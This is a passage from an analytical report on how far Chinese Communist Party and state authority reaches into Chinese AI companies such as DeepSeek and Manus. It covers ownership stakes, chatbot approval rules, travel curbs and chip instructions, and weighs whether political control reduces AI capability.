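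## How far party authority reaches inside Chinese AI companies

The Chinese Communist Party claims much wider authority over private firms than American officials do. Chinese officials can stop a founder from selling his company to foreigners, launching a chatbot without approval or boarding a plane. It is much harder to establish whether they also control how his company trains its models or what its researchers work on.

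### Party committees

The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to let it operate. A large AI company will easily have three members.

In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, the party's constitution gives the party organisation softer tasks, such as making sure the company obeys the law, leading the trade union and promoting the firm's healthy development. The organisation has no formal right to approve a private company's budget, products or training runs.

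A company's party committee may have more influence than its formal powers suggest, because the party secretary may also be a senior manager and the committee answers to a party organisation outside the company. The Central Committee's plan to move supervision of internet companies' committees to higher-level authorities would strengthen that outside connection. But committees do not publish minutes, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a founder consults the committee before every important decision or treats it as a social club.

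### Golden shares and board seats

A golden share gives the state more clearly defined powers. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) traces the Chinese version to 2013, when the party proposed "special management shares" for restructured state media companies. A fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has since bought stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Such a stake is often only 1 percent, but it can carry a board seat and a veto over investments and the appointment of executives. An official with these rights could block an acquisition or a new chief executive, but the rights would be much less useful in a dispute over how to train a model.

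State companies also get board seats through larger minority stakes. The state-owned telecoms company China Mobile agreed to buy 15 percent of the speech-recognition company iFlytek and later held about 12 percent. It nominates a director, who sits on a committee on long-term strategy, large investments and research priorities. This comes closer to influence over research than a golden share does, but the committee only advises, and China Mobile promised not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

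Cheng and Lim examined 15 companies that the science ministry had named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. State ownership averaged 6.17 percent in December 2024, and ten companies had none. This average can mislead because it covers parent companies, while the state's golden shares are often in subsidiaries, so Tencent appears with zero state ownership. Cheng and Lim also give inconsistent counts of the companies controlled by state-backed shareholders, first three and then only one, the camera maker Hikvision. The ministry's list is also old and leaves out DeepSeek and ByteDance.

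### The National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies can ask companies for help. People who obstruct them risk up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

An agency could plausibly use this law to ask an AI company for its users' conversations or for access to a model. But the law is a poor basis for telling a laboratory to change its research programme, because that is not intelligence work.

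Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to cooperate extends, since the law does not define cooperation and the phrase "in accordance with law" implies some limits. A Chinese court is unlikely to enforce those limits against the intelligence services. Because requests must be kept secret, the public would probably never hear of one, so a lack of known cases is very weak evidence of how often agencies make them.

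### Approval before release

The rules on public chatbots are much easier to study. In July 2023, seven agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect that August. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power or damages national unity. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the internet regulator.

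A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, explains how a company should test its model. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political ones. Human testers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and 90 percent must be acceptable.
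3. It tests the model on questions it should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent.
4. It tests the model on questions it should answer. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent.
5. It submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials can run tests of their own before they register the service.

The fourth step is the most politically significant. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass it by making the model refuse to discuss politics. The model has to give answers the authorities find acceptable, which may affect its training as well as the filters around it.

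Officials have other ways to control content after release. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues describe how registration and the "Qinglang" internet clean-up campaigns shape training data and the output of public services without officials having to single out a company.

However, the 2023 measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without registering it under these rules.

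### Summonses and quiet instructions

Regulators can also summon executives for a talk, a practice known as *yuetan*. The Cybersecurity Law allows provincial and higher authorities to do this when they find a significant security risk. Officials can raise almost any subject in these meetings, and if they issue no written order, the executive has nothing to challenge in court. An unwritten instruction could affect decisions that no published rule covers, including decisions about research. It leaves little evidence, and outsiders usually learn of it only when someone talks to a journalist.

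### State investment in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's search for money in 2026 gave the state a chance to buy some control. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 and financed it through his hedge fund business. He controlled 89.5 percent of DeepSeek before it took any outside money, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reports that he had long refused outside investors but now needed to pay for computing capacity and better staff benefits.

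On May 6 Exame reported that the state's main chip investment fund was negotiating to lead the first round, and suggested that DeepSeek might become a state project. The result was much more modest. The company raised about 51 billion yuan in June, of which Liang himself provided about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The national AI fund, which got its initial capital from the chip fund, put in about 980 million, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. That was less than 2 percent of the round. A stock-exchange filing in July implied that the whole company was worth 350.88 billion yuan, so the fund's stake would be about 0.3 percent:

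0.98 billion ÷ 350.88 billion = 0.28 percent

The national fund got better treatment than other investors. Everyone else invested through partnerships that Liang manages and received no votes, while the fund apparently kept its voting rights. Its stake is too small to outvote Liang. A golden-share veto would let it block decisions anyway. The reports do not describe one, but DeepSeek has never published the terms, so a veto cannot be ruled out.

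State-backed investors were far more prominent in DeepSeek's second funding round than in its first. The second round raised 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined. Citing that report, 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場* puts their share of the money at 27 percent, up from 2 percent in the first round. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each invested 8 billion yuan.

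This money bought no votes. The 31 new investors joined a partnership that owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. A company that is 99 percent Liang's manages the partnership, even though that company's own share of it fell from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent. If state-backed investors hold 27 percent of the partnership, they own about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek through it without being able to vote on anything:

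0.27 × 17.265 percent = 4.7 percent

DeepSeek separated investment from voting rights to protect the independence of its research, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. The company gave investors limited information and almost no room to negotiate, and some state investors stayed out because of the structure. In June, Jiang (2026) had already concluded in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the first round secured founder Liang's control. Liang had repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to building AGI.

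No official has publicly explained what the state wanted from these investments. The investors' names are well documented, because Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) took them from updated company registration records. The information on the state's 27 percent share, the voting terms and DeepSeek's motive comes from press reports.

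Liang's terms are good evidence that a sought-after Chinese founder can bargain with state investors. They don't show that he could refuse an order from the party, which has plenty of power over him that doesn't depend on shares. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, which will give regulators another approval they can withhold, but a prospectus should also show outsiders whether the national fund has special rights.

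### The order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus

The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. In May 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, which then moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way around American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

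In January 2026, several Chinese regulators, including the commerce ministry and the antitrust authority, began reviewing Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, then prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the purchase, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta had already closed the deal and built Manus's technology into some of its products.

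Both companies complied. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June 12. On August 11, Manus announced that it would become independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). It also said it would delete data that users had generated since December 29. Meta maintained that the purchase had been lawful.

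It is less clear how the NDRC justified its authority over a company registered in Singapore. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* says that Chinese law treats technology developed in China by Chinese teams as a domestic asset wherever the owner is registered. It also reports that Manus still had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought it, but China Money Network says the company had closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff. If China Money Network is right, the order applied to a company that had largely left China, and the founders' presence there may have mattered more than any legal theory.

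The NDRC's order and the separation are well established, and even the state newspaper China Daily called the separation a rare unwinding in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). The state's motives are known partly through press reports. Officials had called the sale a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. A person familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that the order was mostly a warning against similar deals and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and Trump, because a completed purchase is hard to reverse, but the companies did reverse this one.

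Other founders have good reason to take the warning seriously. As the consultant Duncan Clark put it, "If you start in China, you stay in China." Beijing has also reportedly begun requiring approval for American investment in ByteDance and two AI start-ups, Moonshot AI and StepFun.

### Limits on foreign travel

The state has also restricted the people who build AI, starting with travel advice. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported, and some engineers in private companies already had to report their travel plans.

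By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. State-owned companies have long kept their senior executives' passports, but extending such controls to private companies is unusual. Officials decide whom to restrict based on each person's importance to the country, so a junior researcher with rare skills could need approval even if her manager does not.

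The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that the authorities later extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The aim is probably to stop executives from leaving for good, since an executive whose family cannot come along has a strong reason to return.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The industry ministry did not respond to questions about either, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not comment on the first, so it is unclear how many people need permission, how often officials refuse it and whether any company has objected. The evidence is firmer for a separate set of rules that took effect on September 15. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial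 or technological security". The published rules give officials a formal power to keep an AI researcher in the country, even if they rarely use it.

The policy could backfire, because engineers who want an international career may now leave China earlier, before they are important enough for officials to notice.

### The case for bargaining

Cheng and Lim describe the state as an investor, a regulator and a customer, and find that it negotiates with companies to some extent in each role. They dispute the view that the state gives orders and companies carry them out.

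Their best evidence concerns local governments, where officials who want promotion compete for AI companies with subsidies, cheap land and lenient supervision. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis on public roads although China had no national law on who would be liable for an accident. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Meituan began delivering meals by drone in Shenzhen in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator formally approved the service.

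Companies also help write the rules. Robin Li of Baidu used his seat on China's top political advisory body to propose laws that would help self-driving cars, and Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature. Cheng and Lim treat these seats as giving influence in both directions, since a founder can lobby for his company and the party can monitor him.

The state is a stricter customer than people often assume. One contract with the facial recognition company Yitu required it to hand over the source code of a custom system and delete the police's data. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese AI companies can freely reuse government data, though a contract doesn't prove compliance. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that companies may have informal arrangements that outsiders cannot see.

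Their examples mostly involve companies and officials who wanted the same thing. Baidu wanted to run taxis in Wuhan and city officials wanted the company there, so their cooperation is little evidence of what happens when the party objects to a company's plans. Companies also have this bargaining power only within China. A founder who dislikes Wuhan's terms can move to Shenzhen, but Manus could not escape Beijing's authority by moving to Singapore.

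The number of Chinese developers also helps the state. Jernite and colleagues count twelve Chinese organisations that have trained models with at least 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with six in the United States. If one resisted, Beijing could turn to the other eleven, so it has better alternatives than the Pentagon had when it relied on Claude.

### Cycles of lax and harsh regulation

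In her 2024 book *High Wire*, Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that Chinese companies can seem free at some times and constrained at others because officials take their cue from the top leadership. While leaders want growth, regulators leave companies alone and problems build up. When leaders become alarmed, agencies rush to show their zeal and often go too far. Leaders eventually relax because of the economic damage, and the cycle starts again. Her main example is the crackdown on internet companies that began in 2020.

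On this view, a lightly regulated company may not stay that way. Cheng and Lim collected their ownership data in December 2024, when the leadership was encouraging AI companies and before the travel rules and the Manus order. However, the cycle does not fit 2026 perfectly, because officials were tightening control over foreign deals and travel while state-backed investors were putting large sums into DeepSeek on Liang's terms.

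Zhang's more recent account fits that combination better. Writing in The Wire China, she sets out an idea she developed with S. Alex Yang of London Business School, which they call "platform state capitalism". They compare the government to the operator of a large digital platform, which does three things:

1. It attracts companies with subsidies and other incentives.
2. It regulates how the companies deal with one another.
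3. It makes leaving very difficult, so that rivals cannot take what the platform has built.

The Manus order and the travel limits are clear examples of the third. They also help explain why Beijing could be relaxed about DeepSeek's voting structure, since the state has less need to outvote Liang if he can't easily sell to foreigners or move his staff abroad.

Zhang interprets the national AI fund's investment as a way to tie DeepSeek's products more closely to Chinese chips. DeepSeek has reportedly adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which should encourage other developers to use those chips. This is plausible, but DeepSeek was working with Huawei before the fund invested, and a 0.3 percent stake would not give the fund much say over engineering. American limits on chip exports gave DeepSeek a good commercial reason to cooperate with Huawei regardless of the fund.

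The platform comparison also makes the arrangement sound more voluntary than it is. An app developer chooses to join a platform and usually doesn't need its permission to travel.

### Which decisions the party controls

| Decision | Main instrument | Evidence of control |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the company to a foreign buyer | NDRC order | Strong: the buyer and the company both complied |
| What a public chatbot may say | Security assessment and registration | Strong: published rules and tests |
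| Whether key staff may go abroad | Exit bans and required approval | Strong for the legal power, moderate for its everyday use |
| Accepting American investment | Government approval | Moderate: mainly press reports |
| Research direction | State investment, party committees, informal instructions | Weak |
| Training methods | Content rules | Weak, except for the choice of data and political answers |
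| Internal safety choices | Possibly informal instructions | Very weak |

The party's control is best documented for decisions that involve other countries or reach the public. Officials can easily see a foreign sale, a trip abroad or a chatbot's answer, and they can punish a violation without understanding how the model works.

State influence over research direction is hard to judge, partly because companies and the state often want the same thing. Liang wants to build AGI, and Beijing wants China to lead in AI. His freedom to pursue AGI would be stronger evidence of his independence if officials had asked him to work on something else. The DeepSeek investments don't provide a documented case of a laboratory dropping promising research on official instructions, or continuing it despite them, which would be a good test.

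The state affects some training decisions. Developers have to remove forbidden material from their data and train models to give acceptable answers to political questions, and instructions about which chips to buy can affect the engineering. But a company can meet all these requirements and still choose its own model design, training methods and research staff. None of the published rules described here removes those choices, though a private instruction could.

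Outsiders know least about internal safety choices, such as whether a company tests a new model for hacking ability before its own staff use it, or stops training when a result looks dangerous. The 2023 measures concern services for the public, and a model can pass every political test while being very good at breaking into computers. A party secretary could presumably raise this with the founder, but only if someone in the laboratory told him that the model existed and what it could do.

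## Whether political control costs a country capability

A government that makes its AI companies obedient may end up with worse AI. If officials favour loyal founders over able ones, some of the best people will leave, choose another career or avoid ideas that might cause offence. But a state can also give its companies money and data and regularly buy their products, and Chinese companies have made rapid progress under party rule. Economists and political scientists have studied both possibilities, but mostly among rulers' ministers and facial recognition firms rather than frontier AI laboratories.

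### Why rulers may prefer less able people

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler choosing a chief minister, or vizier, who may later have to decide whether to join a plot. An able vizier is better at judging whether the plot will succeed, so he can safely betray a ruler who is about to fall. A less able one can't tell, and he is more likely to stay loyal because a ruler who survives will punish traitors severely. Weak rulers have the most to fear from plots, so they have the most reason to appoint less able viziers. Sonin calls this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is a poor tool for precise forecasts.

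*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a ruler whose successor may hire his subordinates if he falls. An able subordinate presumably has a better chance of being hired, so he has less reason to protect the current ruler. In this model, rulers who value economic performance hire abler people and lose power sooner. Rulers choose incompetent people more often when they care more about the distant future, or when competence makes less difference to the results.

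Unlike a vizier, a technology founder is more likely to refuse a request, sell to a foreign buyer or move abroad than to lead a palace coup. That may change if AI becomes as powerful as some people expect. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which the subordinate can try to replace the ruler, much as some people fear the head of an AI company might seize power.

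The theory suggests that rulers should tolerate talented founders in frontier AI, where competence matters enormously. It also suggests that rulers can keep such founders loyal by taking away their outside options. Beijing's limits on foreign travel and its order to unwind the sale of Manus both do this.

### When loyalty is worth the loss

Suppose that a government values a company at its capability minus the expected cost of its refusals:

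value = capability − (chance of refusal × cost of a refusal)

With invented numbers, an independent firm has a capability of 10 and a 30 percent chance of refusing an important request. A loyal firm has a capability of 6 and a 5 percent chance of refusing. The government is indifferent between them when:

10 − 0.30*c* = 6 − 0.05*c*, which gives *c* = 16

| Cost of a refusal | Value of independent firm | Value of loyal firm |
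|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

A government with several suppliers loses little if one of them refuses a request, and should usually prefer the more capable firm to the more loyal one. Loyalty might reasonably come first when a government is at war and has only one supplier.

The result also depends on how much capability the government gives up by choosing a loyal firm. If the loyal firm had a capability of 9, the government would prefer it once the loss from a refusal exceeded 4. If loyalty didn't reduce capability at all, the government would have no reason, by this measure, to tolerate independence. People who see companies as a check on the state would object that some refusals are good for the country, which the formula doesn't account for.

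A government can also keep the more capable, independent firm and make it harder for that firm to refuse. Suppose travel bans and limits on foreign sales reduce the firm's chance of refusing to 10 percent, but drive away enough people to lower its capability to 9. The government would then prefer it to the loyal firm until the loss from a refusal reached 60. Beijing has given DeepSeek's founder generous funding terms but restricted travel by its staff, which would make good sense if these numbers were roughly right.

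### The crackdown from 2020 to 2022

China's campaign against its technology companies is an obvious test, because the party moved suddenly against firms it had mostly left alone. Jack Ma criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech on October 24, 2020. Ten days later the authorities halted the listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before its shares were due to start trading. Ant had planned to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a record for a listing. In April 2021 the antitrust regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. That July officials ordered app stores to remove Didi's ride-hailing app and banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects.

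Dan Wang and Julian Gewirtz, who both write about China, argued in mid-2026 that the effects of the crackdown were still visible. They wrote that Alibaba's shares had lost around two-thirds of their value, that venture funding had collapsed and that people at Chinese AI laboratories complained bitterly about government overreach. Their short opinion piece does not separate the crackdown from other causes.

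Beijing's crackdown is only one possible reason for the fall in Alibaba's shares. Covid lockdowns held back Chinese consumers until the end of 2022, the property market slumped, newer rivals such as Pinduoduo took customers, and rising interest rates hurt technology shares everywhere. Meta lost 64 percent of its market value in 2022 and Amazon lost about half, although Washington had carried out no comparable crackdown. Meta recovered within about a year, whereas Alibaba was still far below its 2020 peak long afterwards. This suggests that Alibaba suffered more lasting damage, though a weak Chinese economy could explain some of it.

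A fairer test would compare Alibaba with companies that faced the same economy but no new pressure from regulators. Suppose such companies had lost half their value (another invented number). Alibaba would have kept 33 percent of its value instead of 50, so the crackdown would have cost its shareholders about a third of what they would otherwise have had, rather than two-thirds.

Venture funding also fell partly because American investors withdrew. They faced political pressure at home, and since January 2025 US rules have restricted their investments in Chinese AI. Some companies could still raise money, and DeepSeek's second funding round in 2026 was very large. Venture money has become more concentrated, and more of it comes from the state.

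The figures on new companies look even worse, but they are the least reliable. In 2024 the Financial Times reported, using data from the Chinese provider IT Juzi, that founders started 51,302 companies in 2018 and only 1,202 in 2023. The first figure is from two years before the crackdown, so some of the fall may have come before it. Databases of this kind also tend to add a start-up only after it has raised money or attracted publicity, so they undercount start-ups from recent years.

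The campaign mainly hit online shopping, finance, games and tutoring, while the party continued to encourage chips and AI. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023. Some engineers and investors may have turned to AI because officials had made consumer apps less attractive, so the crackdown could have mildly helped Chinese AI even as it hurt Chinese business. But a founder who saw what happened to Ma might instead have started a company in Singapore, or not started one at all, and neither choice would appear in the data as harm from the crackdown.

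### Washington's Jack Ma moment

Wang and Gewirtz compare Ma's fate with Anthropic's. They argue that in both cases the head of a fast-growing company offended the government while the company was preparing to go public, and the government retaliated more harshly than anyone expected. They count both the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the June 2026 order that cut off its newest models as retaliation. They think such "self-destructive" American actions may threaten AI development more than Chinese competition does.

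They expect the United States to suffer less than China did, and so far they seem to be right. Anthropic's models returned within three weeks, the company won most of its case in California, and its revenue kept growing during the dispute. In China, Ant never got its listing back, and Ma could not realistically sue.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about what founders and investors may come to expect. Even a short suspension can persuade a customer to choose another supplier, or a founder to give officials a say before officials ask. Wang and Gewirtz blame both sides. They want the heads of AI companies to stop making panicked claims about their products without a plan for working with the government on the risks, and officials to avoid a breakdown of trust.

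### Instructions about chips

Beijing's instructions on chips affect training more directly than the crackdown did. Since 2025 the government has at times kept out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let the company sell. In September 2025 the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying and testing Nvidia's AI chips, according to *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers* (2025). The order covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.

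That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much better H200. Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* puts its performance at roughly six times the H20's. Beijing then gave companies a confusing series of instructions:

- In the first week of January 2026, officials asked some companies to halt their H200 orders, and The Information expected them to require purchases of domestic chips, RTÉ reported.
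- Customs officers reportedly received orders to block the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*, although other reports suggested that Beijing would allow them in special cases.
- By January 23, regulators had told Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that they could prepare orders, as Bloomberg's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026) describes.
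- In July, officials planned to let the largest AI companies buy fewer than 200,000 of the chips, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026).

Washington had formally cleared H200 exports by mid-January, leaving Beijing's hesitation as the main barrier, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The Chinese government wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and was also concerned about security. The chips had to pass through American territory so that Washington could collect its 25 percent share of each sale, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities.

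Trivium China reports that the ration was less than half of what the companies had requested. This fits The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026), which says Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order over 200,000 H200s. Tech Newsday, however, puts total Chinese orders at more than two million, nearly three times Nvidia's stock. If that is right, the companies would have received less than a tenth of what they ordered, though buyers often order more than they need when they expect shortages.

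Officials designed the ration to limit the damage. Companies could use the H200s only to train models and had to use Chinese chips for inference (answering users' requests). Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so a fault in one can disrupt the rest. Inference can be spread across many smaller groups of chips, which makes weaker hardware easier to use. But the government also restricted the H200s to public data, so a company could not use them to train on its customers' records.

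The best-known report of harm to training concerns DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the switch delayed the model. If this account is accurate, following an official preference set one of China's best laboratories back by several months.

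The policy may still benefit China later if, as Angela Zhang expects in The Wire China, popular models draw other developers to domestic chips. Companies that learned to work with Huawei's chips early are also less exposed to new American restrictions. Beijing in effect accepted slower progress while Nvidia chips were still available in exchange for that protection.

By December 2026, American rules were pushing companies toward Chinese chips more than Beijing's orders were. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and computing to domestic suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. But Chinese factories could not meet the demand, so Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance may not get enough chips even if they have the money.

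### Evidence that the state can help

Two studies of facial recognition in China found that government contracts made companies more productive. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied contracts that local police and other security agencies signed after political unrest. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022; in print 2023) examined whether access to the government's data helped the companies.

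The researchers collected almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 7,837 facial recognition firms, of which 1,095 had at least one contract with a security agency. They counted the new software each firm registered with the industry ministry, then used a machine-learning model to separate products for the government from those for commercial customers.

*AI-tocracy* has three steps:

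1. The researchers matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with local contracts. Security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest.
2. They tested whether the technology worked. Weather that normally makes unrest more likely had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more of it.
3. They followed each firm before and after its first contract with a security agency in an area of above-median unrest, and compared the change with that in firms that had no such contract at the time.

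| | *AI-tocracy* | *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* |
|---|---|---|
| Contract studied | First security contract, after local unrest | First security contract, in an area with many surveillance cameras per person |
| Main comparison | Firms without such a contract | Firms with a security contract in an area with fewer cameras |
| Period after the contract | Two years | Three years |
| Additional software | About 10 products (48.6 percent), of which about 5 commercial | About 2 commercial products |

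The contracts studied in *AI-tocracy* also tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting. Firms without contracts did not suffer noticeably, so the winners probably did not gain at their rivals' expense.

The smaller effect in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* may be more informative. Every firm in its main comparison had won a security contract, so political connections and official prestige are less likely to explain the difference. Some firms got much more video of faces from the camera networks, and they could use the same data or algorithms to build other products, such as a system that tracks shoppers in a store.

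Some of the results are less certain than the headline figures. Beraja and colleagues also compared security contracts with contracts from banks, hospitals and other public bodies in areas with equal unrest. Security contracts led to almost 10 more products than the others. Adjusting for firm size and contract value reduced the estimate to about four, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate remained significant when they used the weather to predict unrest, and they argue that adjusting for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure. In the other study, the model that classified products by customer had a median accuracy of 72 percent, so the split between commercial and government software is approximate.

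More products do not necessarily mean better technology, and *AI-tocracy* describes the new software as mostly small inventions rather than breakthroughs. The studies also compare Chinese firms with one another, all under the same party's rule. They show that a firm benefits from having the police as a customer, but not how well the industry would have done in a country where founders were safe from the state. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of losing property to the government could outweigh the benefits they found.

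Frontier laboratories probably gain less from this kind of contract. The Chinese police have an enormous amount of street video showing people's faces, but it is of limited use for training a model to write code or prove theorems. The state could help more by providing computing power or scientific and medical records.

Police demand may also make a country very good at facial recognition while drawing its engineers away from more valuable work. In a working-paper version of *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman warn that a surveillance state's purchases can distort innovation, crowd out other work and infringe on civil liberties.

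### The gap between Chinese and American models

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. The leader scored about 1,500 points, so its lead was about 40 points, which means people would prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small advantage in ordinary conversation, but the gap may be larger in difficult work.

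The research institute Epoch AI measured the gap in time instead. Using an index that combines many tests, it calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Both estimates predate Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the American restrictions of November 2026, so the gap may well have grown.

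Even an exact figure would not measure how much party control reduces capability, because American policy affects the figure too. Washington began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022 and tightened the rules a year later to stop Chinese companies from ordering through overseas affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Many Chinese developers then rented Nvidia chips in data centres in South-east Asia. Since November 19, 2026, data centres have needed an American licence to provide large amounts of that computing power to Chinese companies.

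The new rule is already affecting plans. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A company's newest flagship is on average three months old with releases every six months, and six months old with yearly releases. Moving to yearly releases would therefore put Moonshot another three months behind on average, even if each new model were just as close to the frontier at release.

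Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release a flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, but had to postpone it. The Business Times reports that American defences against distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, were partly responsible. The chip rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly slows the refinement of existing models, while losing remote computing power hurts the enormous training runs that produce new ones.

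Distillation distorts the comparison in the other direction. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. If Chinese companies learned a lot this way, their models' scores partly reflect American research, and party control may have reduced China's own AI capability more than the scores show. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design.

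American companies also have far more private money than Chinese ones, so a gap of seven months is surprisingly small. This could mean that party control reduces capability only a little, that Chinese engineers are unusually efficient, or that catching up is much cheaper than leading.

Comparing Chinese companies with each other avoids some of these problems, because they all face the same American rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been building systems with Huawei. If the companies that moved to domestic chips early keep releasing strong models in 2027 while the others slow down, Beijing's instructions will look wiser than they did in 2025. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long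 training runs.

Political control may also make such problems harder to discuss. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, wrote an online post called "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", which circulated widely in the industry until someone took it down. The Straits Times does not identify who removed it. If censors did, they suppressed a warning that officials and investors could have used.

### Russia and the Gulf

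Russia is an example of a state with a lot of control over its companies but few chips. Yandex, the country's leading search company, had a Dutch parent and American shareholders. Its founder, Arkady Volozh, called the invasion of Ukraine "barbaric" in 2023. In July 2024 the parent finished selling the Russian business to a group of Russian investors for about $5.4 billion, after the discount of at least half that Moscow demanded from departing foreign owners.

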